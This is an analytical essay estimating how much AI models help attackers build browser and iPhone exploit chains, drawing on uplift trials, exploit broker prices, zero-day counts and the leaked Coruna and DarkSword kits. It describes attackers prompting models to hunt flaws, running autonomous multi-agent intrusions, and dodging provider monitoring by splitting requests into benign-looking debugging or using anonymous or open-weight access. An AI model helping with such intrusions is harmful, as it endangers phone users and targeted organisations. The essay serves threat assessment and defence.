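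The trial was out of date before RAND published it in May. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two models available in April, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour and all of them for less than $20. The trial's participants had eight hours. The instructions to Claude Code contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person only had to deal with programs that had stopped responding. The tools differed as well as the models, since the participants had used chatbots, which give advice, while Claude Code carries out the attack itself.

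Models have improved a great deal since RAND's trial. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI has built. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much AI helps attackers now. It is even less useful for judging how much AI helps professional exploit teams, because RAND deliberately excluded experts.

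A trial from November 2026 is closer to professional work. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours to break into a test network. They paired participants by penetration testing experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. They also ran the same tool once by itself.

| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone (one run) |
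|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | 76 |
| Found a flaw inside the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

AI clearly helped the participants. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. Whether the people helped the AI depends on the measure. The average person with AI had fewer findings than the AI alone, so complementarity was about −7 findings. For access to the internal network, complementarity was 50 percentage points, because 65% of people with AI got in, compared with 15% of those without it, and the AI alone did not. Network access is the more relevant measure for an exploit chain, which requires crossing every barrier.

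But the AI alone had only one run, which would have failed about a third of the time even if the AI had been as likely to get in as the people who used it. The logs make it more plausible that people mattered. Left alone, the AI kept attacking one web application and collected most of its findings without getting deeper. One participant, whose copy had stalled on the same application, directed it to a different application, which led into the internal network. Another rejected the AI's conclusion that it had run out of options and asked for a broader search, which succeeded. A third accepted a similar conclusion and stopped.

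People with AI also tended to try the same things. Of the 13 who got into the internal network, 12 used the same entry point. Two people without AI got in through a gateway that none of the AI users managed to exploit, and someone without AI got the highest score in the trial. The same researchers also surveyed penetration testers, and 87% of those who used AI said they still had to intervene.

Nobody told the participants in Yu and colleagues' study where the flaws were or which ones to pursue, so the study tested a type of judgement that exploit teams need. The work differs, though, because a tester who cannot get past one machine can usually try another, while a team that needs to leave Chrome's renderer has to get through the process sandbox. Eight hours is also too short to show what a team does after being stuck for a month.

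### How much time developers thought they saved

The large time savings that exploit teams report depend on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. In 2025, METR tested such guesses in ordinary programming. It collected 246 tasks from the to-do lists of 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most tasks were expected to take an hour or two.

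The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that they thought it was making them faster, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. On those averages, a task that would have taken 60 minutes without AI took 71 with it, and the developers believed it had taken 48.

That result reflects the AI tools of early 2025. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) dates the data to February through June of that year and describes a second trial that began in August with more developers and newer tools. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more), so neither figure rules out a slowdown. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late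 2025, and by more than these figures suggest, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most had dropped out of the trial.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the second trial, estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they could not judge by how much.

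People also misremember. In METR's 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was running a trial that measured a slowdown. Most respondents were not in the trial, and value is not the same as speed, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

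For exploit developers, this kind of error matters less when the claimed gain is large. The developers in the first trial overestimated the speedup from AI by a factor of about 1.5. If XBOW's lowest estimate, a thirtyfold saving of labour, were wrong by the same factor, the true saving would still be twentyfold. Calif estimates that its Chrome chain took half as long as it once would have, and the same correction would reduce that twofold speedup to about 1.3. A developer who claims to be 1.4 times as fast with AI might be slower with it.

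The error could easily be larger in exploit work, because XBOW and Calif were estimating months of work that nobody did, while METR's developers were judging short tasks in projects they knew well. The start dates, finish dates and model charges that these teams publish come from records, so they deserve more trust than the teams' estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI.

### Whether novices or experts gain more

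The study closest to exploit developers' daily work is about reverse engineering, or working out what a compiled program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to explain how to defeat the security of two small programs. Each participant had a language model's help on one program, chosen at random, but not on the other. The researchers graded the explanations and divided each score by the minutes taken.

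With the model, the novices' rate of understanding nearly doubled and reached the experts' level, while the experts' rate did not change significantly. The experts got through well-known algorithms faster but spent longer on some of the custom code, which is usually what an exploit developer cares about. Participants who used the vulnerability-finding feature more often tended to understand less, and three participants reported a memory flaw that the model had invented. Experts also rated some features as more useful than the results justified, much as the developers in METR's study had.

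Participants in this study used models from 2024 such as GPT-4o, mostly by asking about one function at a time. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa et al., October 2026), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, tested newer models working alone on the same two programs. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the best group of participants in the first study. Nobody tested an expert working with one of these newer models, and an expert may have little to add on programs of fewer than 500 lines.

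RAND's trial is also weak evidence that AI helps novices more than technical participants. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though the difference in speed could be due to chance.

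Data from Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, suggest the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams benefited substantially from AI, while less skilled teams had weaker results with it. This was not a randomised trial, so the best teams may already have had better tools, and weak teams may have turned to AI because they were struggling.

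Both patterns could be real. A chatbot that explains code gives novices knowledge that experts already have. An agent that acts by itself leaves its user with tasks that experience helps with, such as choosing targets and noticing when the agent has gone wrong. Exploit projects in 2026 mostly used agents, so the pattern from the competition may be the better guide to them, although the evidence for it is weaker.

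Aguirre and colleagues' findings give a stronger reason to doubt that novices' larger gains carry over to full chains. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. This raises a score that credits partial progress, but a full chain works only if every stage does. On RAND's harder attacks, which almost nobody finished, even a large gain at the start did not change the outcome.

A large relative gain can be tiny in practice. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of completing a chain, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and raises an expert's from 24% to 35%. The novice's relative gain is larger, but AI would add, on average, only 0.1 chains across 100 novices, compared with 1.1 across ten experts.

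Early results also suggest that novices would have struggled with exploitation tasks. The Austrian student's slowest success was on the exploitation challenge. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for the company behind CAI, reports a 2025 comparison in which CAI needed 28 hours for a set of exploitation challenges that people had solved in 22. In reverse engineering, CAI was hundreds of times faster than people. A novice who relied on CAI at the time would therefore have had the least help with exploitation, where they needed it most.

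This changes once a model can do the whole task. Novices then gain the most from AI, because they could do the least without it. When Sperisen and colleagues repeated RAND's challenges with agents, the instructions they gave the agents required no expertise. If models become able to build full browser exploit chains on their own, a trial that starts afterwards will find the largest uplift among novices, even if experts working with AI had built such chains months earlier.

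## What brokers, exploit sellers and software makers report

Exploit teams have not taken part in published trials, but many sell what they build. If AI has raised their output, the increase should be visible in the exploit market, and later in the attacks that security analysts investigate.

The three routes differ mainly in who would be selling the additional chains.

| | Assisted route | Autonomous route | Novice route |
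|---|---|---|---|
| Who sells the additional chains | Teams that already sold chains | Companies that can pay for model time but employ no exploit developers | People with no history in exploit work |
| Effect of cheaper supply on price | Falls, if existing sellers compete | Falls further as more companies get a capable model | Falls furthest |
| Effect of faster patching on price | Can rise, because each chain works for less time | Can rise | Can rise |
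| What could look the same without AI | A seller hires more people or buys another team | An established seller sets up a new company | Criminals buy or copy an old chain |

Prices don't reliably distinguish the three routes because they can rise or fall on any of them. Cheaper production pushes prices down, but faster patching means a customer who wants access all year has to buy more chains, which may let sellers charge more.

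Suppose a chain relies on four flaws, and software makers have a 5% chance of fixing each of them in any month. The chance that all four survive the month is 0.95⁴, or 81%, and the chain lasts 5.4 months on average. If AI helps software makers find flaws twice as fast, raising the monthly chance of a fix to 10%, the average falls to 2.9 months. A customer who always wants a working chain would then need about four a year instead of two. Even if the price of a chain dropped from $3 million to $2 million, the yearly bill would rise from $6.7 million to $8.3 million.

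Output can also double with hardly any effect on the number of chains ready for use:

working chains = chains built per year × average life in years

A team that builds two exploit chains a year, each lasting 5.4 months, has an average of 0.9 working chains at any time. If AI doubles the team's output while faster patching cuts the life of a chain to 2.9 months, the average becomes 0.97. The team would sell twice as many chains, but the number working at any time would barely rise.

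Prices for single stages would be better evidence than prices for whole chains. If AI makes engine exploits plentiful while process sandbox escapes still need experts, engine exploits should get cheaper and escapes should not. If models can do every stage without experts, all the prices should fall. There seems to be no public record of stage prices over time, so nobody outside the trade can check this.

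### Price lists

The broker Crowdfense published the best-known recent price list in 2024. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* describes a $30 million buying programme that offered up to $9 million for a zero-click full chain, which takes over a phone without any action by its owner. 9to5Mac gives a range of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, presumably also for zero-click chains given the price. Cyber Security News lists lower offers for browser exploits, which usually need the victim to open a page.

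| Broker | When | What it wanted | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | Before Crowdfense's 2024 list | Remote iPhone takeover with no user action | Up to $2 million |
| Crowdfense | 2019 | Full chain for Android or iOS | Up to $3 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | Zero-click full chain by SMS or MMS | Up to $9 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | iPhone zero-days | $5–7 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | Android zero-days | Up to $5 million |
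| Crowdfense | 2024 | Safari, with privilege escalation | $2.5–3.5 million |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | Chrome, with privilege escalation | $2–3 million |

All of these prices are offers that brokers advertise to researchers. A broker may pay less after testing the exploit, or pay in instalments that stop when a patch comes out. Brokers and their customers rarely confirm a sale, so the payments that outsiders can check are mostly rewards from software makers, such as the one Google paid XBOW.

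Old price lists also still circulate after the offers have lapsed. Zerodium's figures, from a SecurityWeek report on a rise from $1.5 million to $2 million, still appear in discussions of exploit prices, but this doesn't show that the company is still buying. There also seems to be no recent public confirmation that Crowdfense would pay its 2024 prices today. Showing that AI has changed the market since then would require a newer list from the same buyer for the same kind of chain.

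Crowdfense's top offer tripled between 2019 and 2024, an average rise of about 25% a year. AI can't explain much of that, since models at the time could not build browser exploits. Phones had become harder to attack, and brokers may have had more customers. A further rise in the next price list would therefore not rule out that AI had increased supply, because prices might have risen faster without it.

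Crowdfense's $30 million budget is more informative than its top price because it limits how many chains the broker can buy. At its listed prices, Crowdfense could buy four to six iPhone chains or ten to fifteen Chrome chains. If a few established teams doubled their output, some would have to accept lower prices, find other buyers or make only as many chains as they could sell.

A team might also keep its output steady and take the saving as profit. XBOW estimated that a Chrome chain would take 24 to 36 person-months without AI. At Hacktron's rate of $200 an hour, and 160 hours a month, that labour would cost roughly $770,000 to $1.15 million, compared with Crowdfense's offer of $2 million to $3 million. The comparison is loose, because XBOW's chain was for a desktop and Crowdfense's offer was for phones. But a team that cut most of this labour could earn considerably more per chain without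 selling more of them, and with no visible change in the market.

Crowdfense also buys incomplete chains. According to its announcement, as quoted by Security Affairs, payouts start at $10,000 and partial chains are "priced proportionally". A newcomer with a model that is good at engine exploits but poor at the later stages could therefore sell the engine stage and leave the rest to the broker's other suppliers. New sellers could then appear well before any of them could build a full chain, and full chains would still depend on specialists.

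### Rewards for reporting flaws

Software makers compete with brokers for the same flaws, and they have raised some rewards and cut others. In October 2025, Apple's top reward for a zero-click exploit was $2 million, and the company doubled its maximum for attacks over nearby wireless connections to $1 million (Schneier 2025, *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*). Apple has cut its reward for fully bypassing the macOS permission system, which makes applications ask before they open private data, from $50,000 to $5,000. In *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki took the cut as proof that Apple had misjudged how hard such bypasses were to find.

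Apple's rewards do not clearly show that AI has made the easy parts of an attack plentiful, although high rewards for complete attacks and low ones for simpler flaws would fit that explanation. Apple set the high rewards about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a permission bypass is not a stage in taking over a phone from a web page. Apple may simply have been paying too much for those bypasses all along.

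Google's reward for a full Chrome chain, $250,000 under its April 2026 rules, is an eighth to a twelfth of what Crowdfense had offered for a mobile one. Taking the reward still makes sense for a company like XBOW, which can advertise its services with a press release about it. A surveillance vendor has no use for that publicity and would lose the exploit. AI security companies are therefore likely to fill reward lists even if the companies that sell exploits to governments use AI just as much.

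AI may also make rewards less attractive by making duplicate reports more common. Researchers must decide how many tokens to spend on a search that others are running with the same models, and Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki think this could become "closer to a lottery than a skill-based competition". If seven equally fast teams each spent the $40,000 that XBOW spent to find the same chain, and only the first received $250,000, the average payout would be about $35,700 per team, less than each had spent.

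Brokers have the same problem, since they want exclusive exploits. People using the same model tend to find the same way in, as most of the successful AI users did in the trial by Yu and colleagues. An experienced developer who directs the model somewhere unusual has a better chance of finding a chain that nobody else has and that will last. This advantage has little to do with whether the developer can finish a stage.

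### What exploit sellers say about AI

No broker or surveillance vendor appears to have published figures on how AI has affected its output. This is weak evidence about AI's effect, because a seller would keep quiet whether AI had tripled its output or left it unchanged. Admitting to lower costs would invite lower offers, and describing its methods would help its competitors and alert software makers.

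Researchers who study captured exploits have been more open. In April 2026, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki of iVerify, which sells security software for phones, described how they expected AI to change attacks on iPhones. They wrote that AI had already made flaws easier to find, because much of Apple's code is public and models can read decompiled versions of the rest. Turning a flaw into an exploit was harder for AI, they said, because the techniques for getting past Apple's protections were trade secrets of a few companies and government contractors, so a model had no public examples to learn from.

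Two iPhone exploit kits containing many of those techniques, Coruna and DarkSword, then leaked. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki argue that models can now learn the techniques and apply them to new flaws. They write that the techniques "are now in the training data", though this was probably not yet true of models that finished training before March. That may not matter much, because someone with the leaked code can give it to a model and ask for a version that works with a different flaw.

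They expect more organisations to find iPhone zero-days, and organisations that already build exploits to work faster. In one of their scenarios, which is essentially the assisted route, iPhone attacks still require experts, but AI cuts the experts' research and development time from a couple of months to "weeks, days, or even hours". In another, using the models takes so little skill that the criminals who now attack desktop computers move on to phones.

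None of this was measured, and the range from weeks to hours is so wide that almost any gain would fit it. In each of their scenarios, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki conclude that companies need software that detects compromised phones, which is what iVerify sells. Their account of the leaks is more persuasive than their forecast, partly because other analysts found the same kits.

The leaks also weaken one reason for expecting established teams to stay ahead. While the techniques were secret, only those teams could teach them to a model. A newcomer with the DarkSword code now has some of that material, though Apple will have fixed some of the weaknesses the techniques relied on.

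### Zero-day counts

Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The 2025 figure is best treated as a baseline, because it predates models that could reliably turn browser flaws into exploits and lies within the range of 60 to 100 that Charrier and colleagues give for the previous four years.

Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days it says were exploited in 2025 to particular kinds of attackers, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). It attributed 18 of those, definitely or probably, to surveillance vendors, which is 43% of the attributed zero-days and 20% of the total. Charrier and colleagues tie at least ten more to Chinese espionage groups and nine to financially motivated criminals.

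These numbers are too small to show a moderate increase in chain building. If every chain used three or four zero-days, the vendors' 18 would make about five or six chains that year. The true number is probably lower, since some attacks used a single flaw. If an average of six chains were caught per year, the count would vary between two and 11 in about 96% of years by chance alone. Google's count could therefore fall even if the vendors built 50% more chains.

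A zero-day count also misses parts of a chain. Coruna contained 23 exploits, and Google's published analysis matched only 12 of them to a publicly numbered flaw. Most of the other 11 bypassed protections or crossed one of the later barriers. Defenders who see only the first stage of such an attack will record one zero-day, however much work went into the later stages.

Charrier and colleagues predicted in March 2026 that attackers would use AI that year to find flaws and develop exploits faster. They also described a Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 that may have stolen source code from technology companies to find new flaws in their products. They do not link the theft to AI, but stolen source code would be useful to a team with ample access to AI models.

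By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types of flaws they find. This is stronger evidence than a forecast, but a faster pace would be expected under all three routes, and most recorded flaws are in ordinary software that an attacker can exploit without a chain.

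### A zero-day that attackers probably built with AI

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Several prominent criminal groups had been planning to use it together in a mass attack. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for managing computers. Google told the tool's makers and may have stopped the attack before it started.

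The exploit is very different from a browser chain. It required a valid username and password and did not corrupt memory. The tool's developer had written an exception into the login code that trusted something it should not have. Google's analysts say that language models are good at finding this kind of mistake because they can compare the developer's apparent intent with what the code does, whereas fuzzers look for crashes. The case shows that criminals had begun to use AI for new flaws by spring 2026, but it provides no evidence about sandboxes or kernels.

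It is also hard to tell which route the case Google describes belongs to. The groups were experienced criminals, but Google doesn't say how much they knew about finding flaws or what they asked the model to do.

The same report has clearer examples of established groups using AI to do more work. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google considers the resulting collection of exploits impractical to manage without AI. Other attackers tried giving a model a library of more than 85,000 real flaws from a Chinese bug bounty platform so that it would examine code more like a specialist. A suspected Chinese group told Gemini to act as an expert and look for flaws in router software.

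These are existing organisations using AI to do more, as expected under the assisted route. But their targets were mostly easier than browsers, and Google had better evidence of what they asked for than of what they achieved.

By November, attackers were relying less on direct human control. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that spies and criminals were using systems of several AI agents to speed up multi-stage intrusions. These stages are usually steps through an organisation's network, such as breaking into a server and moving on to the next machine. An attacker can often complete them without escaping a browser's sandbox, so autonomous intrusions could become common while full browser chains remain rare.

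### How Coruna and DarkSword spread

Attacks on iPhones became much more common in 2026, and criminals who had never built a phone exploit were suddenly using full chains against the general public. Most of them had bought, copied or downloaded chains that other people had built, so they were not examples of the novice route.

The Coruna kit contains five full exploit chains for versions of Apple's iOS released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) tracks its use by three different actors in less than a year.

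| When | Who used Coruna | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance vendor | Selected targets |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected visitors to compromised Ukrainian websites |
| Late 2025 | Criminals in China | Anyone who opened their fake finance websites on a vulnerable iPhone |

Google could not establish how the kit changed hands but suspects an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. Such a market would affect the number of attackers and also prices, since a chain that can be resold after Apple patches it keeps some of its value.

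DarkSword spread even faster. It links six flaws to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups use it from November 2025, against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. Researchers disclosed the kit in March 2026, and within a week a newer version was on GitHub, a public code-sharing site (Pogorelec, 2026, *An Instagram ad was all it took*). By August, seven or eight independent groups were using the leaked code, according to *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп* (Antipov, 2026).

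Counting those groups as separate producers would give seven or eight chains instead of one. Censys' *What Is DarkSword?* avoids this mistake by comparing files, which showed that one cluster of attackers was running the leaked kit. The attackers log in to a control panel to collect what the kit has stolen, and they don't need to know anything about the flaws it uses.

*MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, November 2026) describes an advertising operation that did little besides deliver other people's exploits. Between May and November it used more than 480 domains to show advertisements in over 47 countries. Someone who tapped one on a vulnerable iPhone could lose their passwords, messages and cryptocurrency. The operators were skilled at buying advertisements and hiding their pages from inspectors. They left exploit development to a supplier, dividing the work much as a legitimate software business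 might.

Pogorelec reports that one iPhone user was attacked twice with the same exploit chain, DarkSword, first through an Instagram advertisement and later through a link. Researchers believe the two groups behind the attacks were unconnected.

Even a leading state group now relies on flaws that software makers have already fixed. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* covers a campaign in which APT29, which works for Russian intelligence, used n-day exploits against iPhones and Android phones. The attackers planted them on legitimate websites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer and an American chemical industry association, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*. If patched flaws are good enough for APT29, a model that turns patches into exploits is more valuable than the term "n-day" suggests, whether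 or not AI built these exploits. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki had warned in April that attackers could wait for Apple to fix flaws already used in attacks, and so known to be exploitable, then have a model rebuild the exploits.

### Signs of AI in the kits

Analysts found signs of AI in Coruna and DarkSword, but outside the exploits themselves. In Coruna, some messages in the program that steals data after the attack contain emojis and read as though a language model wrote them. Coruna's exploits have extensive comments in native English. In DarkSword, the clearest signs are in the part that runs on the attacker's server, where CyberScoop (2026) reports detailed notes typical of a model's output. A researcher who studied the kit told CyberScoop that this makes advanced phone exploits easier to deploy.

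AI can therefore help novices use full chains without enabling them to build any. A criminal with the leaked code has to set up a server, collect the stolen files and adapt the code for new cryptocurrency applications. Models did ordinary programming tasks like these well in 2025. The number of victims could rise a great deal without any increase in the number of people building chains.

MoldyRoost's two newer kits might be different. SilkPath targets iOS versions between those that Coruna and DarkSword attack, and the operators describe it in a code comment as filling the gap after Coruna. GhostWave is meant for phones patched against DarkSword. If GhostWave works, somebody has built at least one new stage since the leak, perhaps by having a model adapt the old ones.

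There seems to be no public evidence that AI helped to build either kit, and the available code is too incomplete to show whether it did. SilkPath's loader was missing from the files Roshan and Stein recovered. GhostWave reuses DarkSword's loader, but the file it needs for iOS 26.3 was also missing. In *Эсплойты уровня спецслужб пошли в тираж для охоты за кошельками пользователей Iphone*, Antipov (2026) adds that the researchers could not confirm any successful attack on iOS 26. GhostWave may be a working new chain, an old one under a new name, or an entry the operators made for an exploit they hoped to buy.

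On 12 November, one of the operators' servers mistakenly exposed part of its source code, along with a history of changes from 27 October to 4 November. Antipov says the operators had been modifying other people's tools. Their comments, in Chinese, are about sending stolen data, keeping up with new versions of wallet applications and crediting each theft to the right advertising channel. The recovered history covers only those nine days, and it shows the operators working on delivery and theft.

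### Why skilled use leaves few traces

Analysts mostly rely on signs of carelessness to detect AI use. Google had high confidence that AI was involved in the login bypass because the script contained textbook-style formatting, many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had made up. Anyone who understood the script could have deleted all of this in a few minutes. A professional team would probably do so routinely, because comments also help defenders, and many teams disguise their code before using it.

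Explanatory notes are weak evidence of AI authorship. Coruna's exploits also contain them, and the oldest of those exploits target versions of iOS released years before AI models could have helped write them. The invented severity score is stronger evidence, since a human author would have little reason to make one up.

Suppose experts produce 100 exploits with AI and leave recognisable traces of its use in 2% of them, while novices produce ten and leave traces in 60%. Analysts who captured all 110 would identify eight as AI-built, two by experts and six by novices. They would conclude that novices made three-quarters of AI-built exploits, although experts had made 91% of them. In practice the bias would be worse, because experts' exploits are also harder to capture.

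AI companies also get evidence from the requests people send to their models. Google could describe some attackers' methods because they had used Gemini. But a company sees only the requests sent to its own models, and a capable user can split an exploit into requests that look like ordinary debugging. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine sends no requests to any company. Professional buyers also have several ways around account limits. Google's May report describes services that sell anonymous access to the best commercial models.

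Coding tools such as Claude Code also leave logs of attackers' requests on the attackers' own computers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines some of these logs. Novices built malicious programs with limited success, while advanced users got "sophisticated and complex outputs". This is some of the best evidence from real attackers that skill still matters. But it comes only from people who failed to protect their logs, and a team whose business depends on secrecy is less likely to be among them.

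Professionals occasionally make mistakes. One group deployed a test version of Coruna, which revealed the exploits' internal names, and DarkSword's developers left their original comments and variable names in place, as Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki found in *Inside DarkSword*. In *Three lessons from DarkSword*, Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) call the leak a rare chance to study the full source code of such a system.

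Another leak, from a team that used AI, could provide evidence that the market doesn't. Coruna gives a rough idea of the pace before AI, with five engine exploits for 51 months of iOS releases, or one for about every ten months, although the kit may not include everything its developers built. If a newer kit from the same developers had a new engine exploit for every two months of releases, and its change history showed the same few people at work, that would be good evidence of expert uplift. A kit of similar quality from people with no earlier exploits would be evidence for one of the other routes, if analysts could rule out a purchase.
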